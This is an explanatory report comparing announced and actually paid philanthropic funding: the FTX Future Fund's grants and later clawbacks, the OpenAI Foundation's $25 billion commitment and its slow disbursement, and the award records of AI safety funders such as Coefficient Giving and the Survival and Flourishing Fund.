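Altman testified that Musk had "not come through on his promises", according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). That is a fair description of what happened to Musk's private offer to cover whatever others did not give, unless he was entitled to withdraw it when the founders turned towards a for-profit. It is harder to say that the other eight funders defaulted, because nobody has published how much each of them agreed to give, or whether all of them had agreed to an amount.

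## How much of the FTX Future Fund's money was paid, and how much was returned?

The FTX Future Fund had awarded more than its minimum target for 2022 when it stopped paying grantees that November. It was part of the FTX Foundation and got most of its money from Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. At its launch in February, the FTX Future Fund (2022) said it planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and could "in principle" manage up to $1 billion. The larger figure was what the fund thought it could spend if it found enough good projects, not a commitment.

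| Date in 2022 | Figure | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| February | At least $100 million, in principle up to $1 billion | Pledge for the year |
| Mid-June | $132 million | 262 grants and investments |
| 1 September | $160 million | Awards |
| October | $90 million | Money "given away", perhaps including unpaid instalments |

In June the fund also expected to approve another $25 million soon, which would explain nearly all of the rise to $160 million. The 41 awards of $500,000 or more came to $109 million, or 83% of the midyear total. The fund had also set aside over $100 million for more than 100 regrantors, who had used about $31 million of it by mid-June. The rest was an internal budget that no grantee had a claim on.

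Some awards on the fund's list were never paid, for reasons unrelated to the collapse. *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* (Kahn, 2022) reported that the fund had pledged $7.5 million to Our World in Data, a publisher of research data. The organisation's trustees turned the money down after checking the donor. A reader of the fund's website also noticed that a $470,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship, listed in late August, had later disappeared without explanation.

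The fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. According to Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022), their letter said there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". This is much stronger evidence of default than anything in the OpenAI case, because the people who had made the awards said the fund could not honour them. But the letter did not say how much was already due, and an instalment due in 2024 was not yet late.

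### How much had the fund paid?

Nobody has published a total for the Future Fund's payments. The closest figure comes from a New York Times article that the Khaleej Times reprinted. In October 2022 the FTX Foundation said it had given away $140 million, including $90 million through the Future Fund. The reporters could not establish how much of the money had reached recipients and how much the foundation had reserved for later instalments.

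If the fund paid the whole $90 million, it paid 56% of the $160 million it had awarded by September and reached 90% of its $100 million minimum with more than two months of the year left. If the $90 million included future instalments, both percentages would be lower.

Building a Stronger Future, a separate Bankman-Fried foundation, awarded the news organisation ProPublica $5 million, payable in three instalments, for reporting on pandemics and biological threats. ProPublica received the first third in February 2022 and expected the rest in April 2023 and April 2024, according to Kahn. About $3.3 million was therefore still unpaid when FTX collapsed, although no payment was overdue.

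The available records give only a wide range for how much of its $160 million in awards the Future Fund paid. If that total included the award that Our World in Data declined, the fund paid at most $152.5 million, or 95%. The largest payments that recipients or the bankruptcy estate have disclosed are $26.8 million to Effective Ventures, at least $6.5 million to the Center for AI Safety and $1.25 million to the Alignment Research Center. These total about $34.5 million, or 22% of the awards. This lower figure assumes that all three sums came through the Future Fund, but some may have come from other parts of FTX.

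The FTX Examiner (2024), appointed by the bankruptcy court to review the investigations into the company, reported a larger total. Lawyers for the estate had contacted over 300 nonprofits that together received more than $200 million from the whole FTX group, not just the Future Fund.

The examiner also reported that FTX had publicly committed at least 1% of its fee revenue to the foundation. The foundation's grants instead came from various bank accounts, several of which mixed customers' money with the company's own.

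### How much was for AI safety?

After FTX collapsed, many reports said it had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI organisations. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a newsletter article, repeated this figure from the New York Times and said it included $500 million for Anthropic and $30 million that the Future Fund had earmarked for AI safety. Another estimate of the Future Fund amount is about $32 million.

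The $500 million was an investment in Anthropic, so the estate could recover it by selling the shares, without demanding anything from the company. It was never available to safety researchers as grant money. Describing the full $530 million as lost safety funding overstates the philanthropic part by a factor of about seventeen.

By mid-June the Future Fund had made 76 awards for AI, worth about $20 million. Regrantors chose the recipients of $11 million of that, often giving small sums to individuals. The later figure of $30 million would be about 19% of all the fund's awards to September. The Center for AI Safety and the Alignment Research Center together received at least $7.75 million, roughly a quarter of the $30 million. How much the other AI grantees received before November is unknown.

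### How clawback works

Grantees that had not received their money could lose only the unpaid part of their award, while those that had received it faced a possible clawback, a demand from the bankruptcy estate to return a payment so it can repay creditors.

US bankruptcy law gave the estate two main grounds for such demands. The estate could challenge payments of existing debts made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy, that is, from 13 August 2022. It could also challenge gifts made in the two years before the bankruptcy if FTX was insolvent at the time, because such gifts left less money for its creditors. State laws can extend that period to as much as six years. Lawyers call such a gift a "fraudulent transfer", but the term does not imply that the recipient did anything wrong.

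The two-year period before the bankruptcy began in November 2020, about 15 months before the Future Fund opened, so it covers every payment the fund made. In a lawsuit against the exchange Binance, the estate also argued that FTX was insolvent by early 2021. If that is right, the fund never had a solvent donor. The law protects some charitable gifts made by individuals, but none made by companies.

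The estate first had to find the payments. AllSides' *FTX Seeks to Recoup Sam Bankman-Fried's Charitable Donations* (2023) noted that the gifts had come through many sources and agreements, and that recipients had already spent some of the money. The estate's lawyers compiled a list of over 1,200 donations, then wrote to recipients and negotiated with them, in part to establish that the money had come from FTX.

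If a recipient was less cooperative, the lawyers used a bankruptcy procedure to demand documents. According to the FTX Examiner, the lawyers asked the court to enforce such a demand against one organisation. It was probably the Center for AI Safety, the subject of the October 2023 filing that PYMNTS reported. If negotiation failed, the estate could sue.

The estate's lawyers started with the largest donations and worked down. They concluded that recovering the smallest ones would probably cost more than it brought in, but the examiner did not give a cut-off. Open Philanthropy, whose legal staff followed the case, knew of many recipients of less than $50,000 who had received clawback letters.

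The estate might give up on such claims because legal fees in a contested lawsuit could easily use up the money at stake. The Future Fund reported that by mid-June 2022 it had made 119 awards under $50,000, worth about $2 million altogether, or roughly $17,000 each on average.

### What recipients gave back

By March 2024 the estate had collected about $70 million from over 50 nonprofits without suing them, according to the FTX Examiner. This total covers all FTX giving, including grants for health and other causes, and the Examiner did not give separate figures for the Future Fund or AI safety. The nonprofits that the lawyers contacted had returned about a third of the money they received, but only about a sixth of them had returned any. This fits the policy of pursuing large donations first.

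The examiner also described a separate lawsuit over more than $71 million in FTX money that had gone to life sciences companies, partly as investments. This figure is for money paid out, though it is almost equal to the figure for money returned.

A large part of the recovered money came from Effective Ventures, two linked charities, one British and one American, that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and other projects. *EV updates* reported in December 2023 that the charities had paid the estate $26,786,503, the full amount they received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. If the examiner's $70 million total includes that payment, it made up 38% of the recoveries.

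The British charity's share was about $4.2 million, which leaves about $22.5 million for the American one. The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* found that the British charity took independent legal advice before settling and told the regulator only after settling. On the American side, an outsider commenting on habryka's forum page guessed that Effective Ventures had probably concluded it had no workable defence for money received in 2022. That guess is consistent with repaying everything.

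Effective Ventures said that the settlement money either came from FTX or had been allocated with the knowledge and support of its original donors. Other donors therefore seem to have covered at least some of the FTX money that the charities had already spent. If so, the collapse cost the charities' supporters more than the awards FTX failed to pay, because some of their own gifts went to FTX's creditors.

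Not every recipient repaid in full. GiveWell's $625,000 settlement was 42% of the FTX money it had handled. The Alignment Research Center said after the collapse that it would return its $1.25 million because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. That statement of intent should not count as a repayment without a record of the transfer.

The public evidence does not settle whether the Center for AI Safety owed back the money it received from FTX, or whether it repaid any. FTX made the payments well within the two-year period, but the request for documents does not establish a debt, and the examiner does not say in discussing recoveries whether the center returned any money.

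Some grantees questioned whether repayment made sense, because FTX expected to pay ordinary creditors in full under its reorganisation plan. A recipient who returns a challenged payment can often file a creditor's claim for the same amount, so a grantee might have repaid the money only to receive it again. But a charity usually gives the donor nothing of value in return, so a judge might reject its claim. A recipient that signed a settlement may also have given up the right to file a claim.

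### The deadline in November 2024

The estate had two years from the bankruptcy filing to sue, and it filed many of its cases in the last few days. White, in *Not just one bad apple*, counted over thirty new suits that November, most of them against exchanges, political groups and business associates. They included five over supposedly charitable payments:

| Recipient | Approximate sum sought | Purpose or field |
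|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | $1.2 million | Preventing pandemics |
| On Ten Productions | $750,000 | Film about the origins of COVID-19 |
| Goodly Institute | $680,000 | AI tools for human decision-making |
| Nonlinear | $570,000 | Charity grantmaking, later AI safety |
| Manifold Markets | $508,000 | Converting play money from bets into donations |

The five claims total about $3.7 million, and each is for at least $500,000. This suggests the estate was willing to sue only over fairly large sums, although five cases are too few to establish a firm threshold. The claims are also only the estate's accusations. According to White, the estate said On Ten never made its film, yet the company released a 90-minute documentary on the subject in 2024.

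After the deadline, the estate probably could no longer sue recipients in the United States unless they had signed an agreement to extend it. A demand letter alone did not extend the deadline. Recipients in other countries could face claims for longer under their own laws, for example up to six years in New Zealand.

The uncertainty affected even money that nobody clawed back. One small grantee waited for the deadline to pass and then gave the entire grant to charities working on global poverty. In the accounts, that grant would count as paid and not returned, but none of it funded the work it was awarded for.

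### Would an endowment have protected grantees?

The FTX Foundation had no endowment to pay grants from. In October 2022 Bankman-Fried called his giving "more of a pay-as-we-go thing" and said he was not liquid enough for an endowment, according to the Khaleej Times. The foundation's board included three of his closest colleagues at FTX and its sister trading firm, Alameda. Grantees with multi-year awards therefore depended on the company staying rich and its executives staying willing to pay.

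After the collapse, some people in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, argued that the foundation should have secured its money early. Bankman-Fried could have given it shares in FTX, and an independent board could have sold them. Investors were eager to buy in 2021, when he sold about $300 million of his own shares. That much cash would have covered the Future Fund's $160 million in awards almost twice. A finance director might have recommended the sale simply because the foundation relied so heavily on one company.

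Critics replied that the fraud caused the failure and that a separate bank account would not have fixed it. If FTX had endowed the foundation with customers' money, the estate could have tried to recover the endowment, as it did the grants. A court might have frozen the assets while it worked out where they came from. The directors also could not properly have kept paying grants once they suspected the money was stolen. Any FTX shares or tokens the foundation had kept would have become almost worthless in November 2022.

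The critics are right about money taken from FTX's accounts. An endowment from that source might even have made recovery easier, since the estate could have claimed one large pool instead of pursuing hundreds of recipients. An independent board would not have changed the estate's claim, which depends mainly on whether the donor was solvent and what it received in return.

It is unclear whether recipients could have kept grants funded by Bankman-Fried's personal share sales. The buyers paid him rather than FTX, so a gift of that money would not have been a transfer from FTX, and the estate's claim to it would have been weaker. But prosecutors or the investors who bought the shares might still have sought the money, since FTX had misled those investors about what they were buying.

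Endowments protect grantees much better when the donor's money was honestly obtained. If an honest and solvent company gives $100 million to a foundation and loses everything to hackers the next day, the foundation can generally keep the gift. The same applies if the donor's fortune shrinks or the donor loses interest. An endowment would have helped OpenAI in 2017, when Musk stopped his quarterly gifts.

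## How much of the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion has been paid?

By early December 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had paid less than $1 billion, or under 4%, of the $25 billion it committed in October 2025. The rest is not late, because the Foundation never set a date for paying it. Unlike the FTX Foundation, the OpenAI Foundation has an endowment, but nearly all of it is OpenAI stock, which is not listed on any exchange.

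OpenAI announced the $25 billion as it finished restructuring. Its commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, and the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of it. In an account of a forum event that week, OpenAI said the nonprofit could start using its resources immediately. But it gave no time frame for the $25 billion, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, and did not say how the money would be split between health research and AI resilience.

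The Foundation's first dated target came on 24 March 2026, when Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the Foundation and the company, wrote in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion "over the next year". *OpenAI Foundation Just Pledged $1 Billion in Grants* (Almeida, 2026) contrasted this with the $7.6 million that the nonprofit gave in 2024. The figures for 2025 come from a tax return that The New York Times obtained and news outlets relayed in early December 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) breaks down the Foundation's assets.

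| Date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $7.6 million | Grants in the year |
| October 2025 | $25 billion | Commitment without a timetable or named recipients |
| 2025 | About $41 million | Grants to more than 200 organisations |
| 31 December 2025 | About $167 billion | OpenAI shares and rights to more shares |
| March 2026 | At least $1 billion | Planned giving over the following year |
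| Early December 2026 | $1 billion | Grants approved in the previous eight months |
| Early December 2026 | Several hundred million dollars | Grants paid |

Adding up the announcements would count some money twice. Taylor wrote that the $1 billion included early spending towards the $25 billion. The $1 billion also covers programmes outside the $25 billion, such as grants to community groups.

### Where the latest figures come from

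The evidence for the last two rows is weak. TMTPost attributed both figures to the tax return, but that return covers 2025, and the eight months began around April 2026. 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), another Chinese news brief, cited The New York Times for the return and then gave the two figures without a source. The figures probably came from the Foundation, through the newspaper. In an August recruiting notice, the OpenAI Foundation had said only that it was "well on our way" to the $1 billion.

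If the figures are right, the Foundation approved about 24 times as much in eight months as it granted in all of 2025. Whether it has already met its March target depends on what Taylor meant by "invest". If approving a grant counts, the Foundation met the target almost four months early, but if only payment counts, it has until late March 2027 to pay the rest, with no schedule before then. "Several hundred million" could mean about $200 million to $900 million, which gives a disbursement ratio of 20% to 90% in early December.

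A billion dollars in eight months is $1.5 billion a year. At that pace, the Foundation would need nearly 17 years to reach $25 billion, even if every grant counted towards the total.

### A $50 million promise from start to finish

The People-First AI Fund is the Foundation's only large promise with a clear beginning and end. OpenAI opened the fund in September 2025, two months after promising the $50 million, and in December the Foundation chose 208 community groups to share $40.5 million. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Foundation to Disburse $40.5 Million in Grants to Nonprofits* reported that the Foundation would pay the groups by the end of the year. The $41 million on the 2025 return is consistent with that plan, although a charity can record a grant before paying it.

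The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* announced the other $9.5 million in spring 2026, less than a year after the original promise. By then the Foundation had awarded the full $50 million.

Community groups competed for the first $40.5 million. Nearly 3,000 organisations applied, and the winners received an average of about $195,000. The board recommended the recipients of the last $9.5 million, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. The Foundation named six, including Every Cure, which looks for new uses for existing drugs, and the Lenfest Institute for Journalism. If those six shared the whole sum, they received an average of nearly $1.6 million.

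The Foundation then committed another $50 million for 2026. It opened applications on 15 June and named 163 recipients on 1 October, with an average grant of about $307,000. Some recipients may pass some of the money on to other organizations. The Foundation said that some grants would help it reach more news outlets, and one recipient, the American Journalism Project, invests in local newsrooms.

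Both rounds were quick partly because the grants were unrestricted, so the Foundation had no research milestones to agree on or check. Each round was 0.2% of the $25 billion, and neither was for AI safety.

### How much has gone to AI safety?

The Foundation gave its first figure for AI resilience in June 2026. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the programme, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants and would share them publicly soon.

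In late November, none of the ten posts on the OpenAI Foundation's news page announced those grants. The Foundation may have paid them anyway, since funders often pay grants without publicity. But the public evidence for the $130 million is still a statement about awards that the Foundation had not yet completed.

| Programme | Known sum in 2026 | Last known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Life sciences and curing diseases | $100 million | First grants announced in April |
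| AI resilience, all four areas | More than $130 million | Finalising awards in June |
| AI model safety, one of the four areas | No separate figure | Unknown |
| Community fund, end of the 2025 round | $9.5 million | Awarded in spring |
| Community fund, 2026 round | $50 million | Awarded in October |

These sums total about $290 million, less than a third of the reported $1 billion. The rest presumably includes later health grants and newer programmes. Between September and November, the Foundation also announced work on public health data, crop forecasts for small farmers, voice technology and city governments.

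Zaremba listed four areas of work within AI resilience, which were engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, young people and AI model safety. He used "model safety" to mean independent testing of AI systems, public infrastructure for checking that companies deploy them safely, and research on keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions. If the four areas shared the $130 million equally, model safety would get $32.5 million, slightly more than the $28 million in technical safety grants that Open Philanthropy had listed for the first ten months of 2024.

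An equal split is a guess. Pandemic work could easily take more than a quarter, because Zaremba's plans for it include protective equipment, air cleaning and medical treatments, which can cost far more than a research team.

The programme's scope has also changed. Taylor's list in March had three areas and did not include cybersecurity. In June, Zaremba added cybersecurity and described the economic effects of AI as part of the wider resilience agenda, although the Foundation funds work on jobs through a separate programme. The Foundation could therefore count jobs grants towards the $25 billion or leave them out. It could also meet the whole commitment while spending most of the money on health.

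These totals exclude the company's own safety research. When lawyers in the Musk trial asked Taylor whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he answered that it was a "grantmaking organization", according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by nonprofit lawyers and advocates critical of OpenAI's restructuring.

The Foundation's tax return for 2026 should partly answer the question by listing domestic grant recipients, but it might not appear until November 2027.

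### Why $167 billion in assets is not $167 billion to grant

At the end of 2025 the Foundation held $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to receive more. Accountants can assign the rights a present value, but the Foundation can't use them to pay grantees. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) explained that the Foundation would get the extra shares only if OpenAI's share value rose at least tenfold within 15 years. The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion in October 2025, which implies that the whole company was worth $500 billion. A tenfold rise in share value would take that to about $5 trillion if the number of shares stayed the same.

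The $140.2 billion in shares is easier to use, but to turn it into cash the Foundation has to find private buyers and agree on a price with them. Private companies also often restrict who may buy their shares. The Foundation could give shares directly to a laboratory, but the laboratory would then have to sell them before it could use them to pay salaries.

A stock market listing would make sales easier. Not For Private Gain wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI was reportedly planning one for 2027 or sooner. Even then, large shareholders usually agree not to sell for the first few months. Afterwards, an owner with a stake this size would have to sell gradually to avoid pushing down the price.

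This is a good reason for the Foundation not to have paid $25 billion, which would have meant selling about 18% of its shares at their year-end value. It is a much weaker reason for any delay in paying the first $1 billion, which would mean selling only 0.7%. Private investors often buy unlisted shares in popular companies, as they did from Bankman-Fried in 2021. Taylor did not explain in March how the Foundation would raise its $1 billion.

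The law doesn't force the Foundation to sell anything, because it is a public charity and so escapes the payout rule.

### What the attorneys general required

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, not to object to the restructuring. Both set conditions, but neither published a minimum for grants or a timetable. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) does not mention the $25 billion, and one clause states that the document contains all the terms the two sides agreed. California therefore has no spending target to enforce, and if the Foundation paid too slowly, the state would have to rely on general charity law or the directors' broad duties.

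Several conditions still affect giving. The directors must act in support of the mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most work, benefits all of humanity. The company must lend the Foundation the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. Members of a board committee must be available to meet California officials twice a year.

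The company must also publish a report at least once a year on progress towards its mission. That duty applies to the company and covers the mission in general, so a report could satisfy it without listing the Foundation's payments.

The attorneys general focused more on what the nonprofit would own, so the agreements did more to protect the size of the endowment than to speed up its use. Delaware, for example, hired the investment bank Moelis as an adviser, partly to secure fair financial treatment for the nonprofit, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

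### Should the Foundation give faster?

Not For Private Gain called the Foundation's hiring and grantmaking slow. In September 2026, the campaign valued the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion. At that value, $1 billion a year would be about 0.5% of the stake, while a private foundation would have to pay out 5%, or $10 billion. The campaign found the pace especially surprising because Altman had recently said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year.

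That forecast also supports giving far more than 5%. If the most dangerous period for AI is the next few years, a safety grant in 2040 may come too late to matter. Delaying health research means people die of diseases that earlier work might have cured. Spending the $140.2 billion in shares evenly would mean giving about $14 billion a year over ten years, or $28 billion a year over five.

Selling shares sooner would also reduce the Foundation's dependence on a single company. EconoTimes reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its internal projections. A fall in the share price would shrink the endowment, and the Foundation has no other large source of money.

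One reply is that the Foundation lacks the staff. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and still had no chief executive in September. In August it was recruiting for more than 20 roles, including a head of grant operations. A small team can award a few large grants more easily than thousands of small ones. Giving away $10 billion a year would take more than 32,000 grants at the 2026 community fund's average of $307,000, or 100 grants of $100 million each.

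The Foundation is short of staff, but it could have started hiring earlier, and its agreement with California entitled it to borrow OpenAI's employees. It has also hired people with relevant experience, such as Jacob Trefethen, who leads the life sciences programme and previously oversaw more than $500 million in science and health grants at Coefficient Giving.

Another reply is that if OpenAI's largest charitable owner sold many of its shares, other investors might take it as a sign of doubt and offer less. The Foundation's assets have also grown while it has waited. If Not For Private Gain's estimate is comparable with the figure in the tax return, they grew by about $33 billion between December 2025 and September 2026, more than the $25 billion commitment. A donor that waits could give more later, provided the gains last and later grants are still useful.

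Selling shares could also weaken the Foundation's control over the company. Its power to appoint the company's directors comes from a special class of stock, which it could keep while selling ordinary shares. But other shareholders can remove directors with a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any twelve months. While the Foundation holds 26% of the votes, removing a director it wants to keep would take about 90% of the remaining votes. If it sold half its stake, that would fall to about 77%. These figures assume that each share has one vote and that everyone votes.

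The last objection is that there may not be enough good projects. This is more convincing for model safety than for medicine or pandemic preparation, where trials, laboratories and equipment could use billions of dollars. Model safety is a small field that cannot hire thousands of experienced researchers in a year, but the Foundation could also pay for expensive things besides salaries, such as computing for independent testers.

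These replies support different rates of spending. Spending tens of billions a year would mean selling 10% to 20% of the shares annually, which looks very difficult before OpenAI goes public. Several billion a year seems feasible now if most of it goes to health and pandemic work. The case for staying near $1 billion a year therefore depends mainly on the Foundation's small staff, and it will weaken as the Foundation fills its open roles.

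### The overlapping boards

Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on OpenAI's board, so the same people decide how fast to sell OpenAI shares and how to protect the shares' value. They also oversee grants for independent testing of AI models, some of which OpenAI makes. Three of the five senior hires that Taylor announced in March had worked at OpenAI. The Foundation says it is a separate corporation and operates independently.

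Not For Private Gain warned that the Foundation might pay for things OpenAI would otherwise have bought itself. In June 2026 the Foundation became a founding partner of RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft appeared to be contributing from their corporate budgets. If OpenAI would otherwise have contributed from its own budget, the Foundation's grant saved the company money and added little to RAISE US's funding.

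The campaign raised a larger concern about OpenAI's proposal that AI companies give the US government a 5% equity stake. OpenAI had not clarified whether it would issue new shares or transfer existing ones, possibly from the Foundation. Using the Foundation's shares would avoid diluting the other investors but leave the Foundation less for grants. The campaign also argued that the Foundation's rights to extra shares reward rapid growth, which could make its directors less willing to slow down a risky model.

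Some critics doubt that the nonprofit controls the company. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called its control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Zico Kolter, who chairs the Foundation's safety committee, later gave some evidence to the contrary at the Musk trial, where he testified that the committee had twice formally requested delays to models and met no resistance. But those requests don't show whether the Foundation is independent enough to sell shares or fund the company's critics.

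The attorneys general tried to reduce the overlap by requiring that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, who is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. His appointment meets Delaware's condition, which requires at least two such directors, including Kolter. California's condition refers to a "current" director, which could mean someone already on the board in October 2025, although a new outsider serves the purpose at least as well.

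## Do the specialist AI safety funders pay what they announce?

Funders that specialise in AI safety have usually awarded more than they forecast. The Survival and Flourishing Fund ran twelve grant rounds from 2019 to 2025, of which nine exceeded their forecasts and none fell below. Coefficient Giving forecast $40 million for a single call for proposals in 2025, and its technical safety grants that year totalled $157 million. Payments are harder to check than awards because these funders rarely publish payment dates and some of their largest recent grants run for two or three years.

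### Coefficient Giving

An outside analysis counted the $28 million in technical safety grants that Open Philanthropy's database listed in late 2024. About $19 million (68%) was for evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI models can do. Excluding those grants, technical safety funding had fallen by about 80% since 2022. The analysis concluded that very few of the grants went directly towards making AI systems safe.

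One of the funder's grantmakers replied that this incomplete total was too low to compare with earlier years, and that test results could make people more willing to accept costly safeguards.

The grantmaker was right about the total. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) gives $46 million for 2024, 64% more than the database had shown in the autumn. Two of the funder's staff have published other totals for the same year, which differ from each other by about a quarter. Alexander Berger, its chief executive, gave roughly $50 million in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025), and Jake Mendel, one of its grantmakers, gave $40 million in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025).

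Berger called Open Philanthropy's 2024 rate of spending "too slow". He blamed the difficulty of hiring qualified senior staff and disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants. Open Philanthropy had therefore held back partly by choice. But he did not say it had missed a spending target for 2024.

In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy invited proposals in 21 research areas and said it expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months, or substantially more if the applications were good enough. Individual grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million.

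Coefficient Giving probably spent more on the call than it forecast, but it has not published a separate total that would confirm this. Its chief executive wrote in a letter that the call helped raise technical safety grants to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 awards. That was $111 million more than in 2024, an increase nearly three times what the funder expected to spend on the call. Some of the increase went to projects outside the call, since the team was also expanding established research groups.

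| Year | Technical AI safety | Technical safety, security and field-building |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $46 million | $168 million |
| 2025 | $157 million | $351 million |
| 2026 | No separate figure | On track for over $1 billion |

The last column shows commitments, taken from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), which was written after August. Field-building means training people and supporting organisations that bring them into the field.

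Coefficient Giving's forecast for 2026 rose during the year. In March its chief executive warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically, because staff wanted to spend time creating organisations that could use more money later. In a spring recruiting notice, Coefficient Giving (2026) expected to give around $1 billion to AI safety and the prevention of catastrophic biological risks combined. The later forecast of over $1 billion excludes biosecurity, which had received more than $150 million by then.

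The funder committed $352 million to this AI work in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. It also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That grant is larger than the funder's technical safety total for 2025.

Much of this money will reach grantees after 2026. Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. If Coefficient pays both grants in equal yearly instalments starting in 2026, it will pay about $58 million of the $138 million, or 42%, in the first year.

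An outsider can't check the totals by adding up the grants in the database. Berger wrote in 2025 that the database generally left out money from donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors supplied over $200 million of the funding Coefficient directed across all its causes in 2025.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has the best public record of forecasts, because it estimates each round's total in advance and later publishes the result beside the estimate. The figures below come from its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* and, for 2025, its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

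| Round | Forecast | Result | Against the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 | $1–2 million | $2.01 million | Just above |
| First half of 2020 | $0.8–1.5 million | $1.82 million | Above |
| Second half of 2020 | $2.5–3 million | $3.63 million | Above |
| First half of 2021 | $9–10 million | $9.76 million | Within |
| Second half of 2021 | $8–12 million | $9.61 million | Within |
| First half of 2022 | $5–10 million | $8.06 million | Within |
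| Second half of 2022 | $8 million | $10 million | Above |
| First half of 2023 | $10 million | $21 million | Above |
| Second half of 2023 | $9–21 million | $21.29 million | Just above |
| 2024, main round | $5–15 million | $19.86 million | Above |
| 2024, AI hardware safeguards | $1–4 million | $4.1 million | Just above |
| 2025 | $10–20 million | $34.33 million | Above |

The results add up to about $145 million, compared with $116.5 million if every round had matched the top of its forecast. The only doubtful case is the second half of 2023, which includes $9.62 million from Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme that Tallinn asked the fund to include. Without that money, the round would have been well inside its forecast range.

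The forecasts have been low so consistently that the fund seems to be cautious by habit. It can easily forecast low because Tallinn can adjust the final amounts after advisers have examined the applications. A laboratory that budgeted from the forecasts would have underestimated how much money the fund had available, though its own application could still have been rejected.

One of the fund's three groups of advisers did fall short in the 2025 round. The fairness group recommended $1.8 million, below its range of $2–4 million, while the freedom group had the same range and recommended $13.99 million. But advisers often chose projects outside their own theme, and applications aimed only at fairness received $3.6 million in total.

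The table's results are better read as awards than as payments. Since late 2023 the fund has described its totals as money it expects to distribute, and it warns that some recommendations may never become grants if they prove too difficult to arrange. For 2025 it published the status of the money on the day of the announcement:

| Status of the 2025 recommendations | Amount |
|---|---|
| Already paid | $6.15 million |
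| Payment pending | $18.47 million |
| Conditional on donations from others | $9.71 million |

The disbursement ratio was therefore 18% on the first day, before any payment could have been late. The paid part was speculation grants, which the fund makes while its main evaluation continues. The conditional part was matching pledges. If no other donors gave anything, the round would still total about $24.6 million, above the top of its forecast.

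The effect on a single grantee can be much larger. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, was recommended for $1,607,000, but $1,392,000 of that was a matching pledge, so it could rely on only 13% of the total without raising more money. The Center for AI Safety received a speculation grant of $433,911, which was more than its final recommendation of $289,000. Across the round, the fund paid $590,000 more in speculation grants than the advisers finally recommended for the same organisations.

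The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) forecast $20–40 million in funding for 2026. That total includes $2–4 million for each of three rounds, on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. AI safety projects compete in the main round, which had a forecast of $14–28 million, so comparing the full $20–40 million with 2025 would exaggerate the planned increase.

### Funders with fewer published figures

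Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy clients, so its totals describe money it "directed". A client may accept a recommendation and pay months later, and the same gift may also appear in the client's own records. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* puts Longview's 2025 total at over $50 million across all its causes, including nuclear weapons. Longview later raised the figure to over $60 million, more than twice the 2024 total.

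It had promised only to grow further in 2026, and it did. The running total on its website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. That increase of $177 million in about six months is nearly three times what it directed in all of 2025. Because it gave no numerical forecast, no disbursement ratio can be calculated.

Schmidt Sciences announced its AI safety science programme in 2025 with $10 million for 27 grants, an average of about $370,000 each. It had already chosen the projects and awarded the money, so the remaining uncertainty is when it will pay the grants. It has not published a total for its later call for proposals, so there is no announced figure yet to compare with what it pays.

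The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund has raised about $30 million over three years but has not reported how much it has paid out. It also contributes to joint programmes. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists it as a partner in a £27 million alignment research fund but does not give its share, and counting the whole £27 million as its giving would greatly overstate its contribution.

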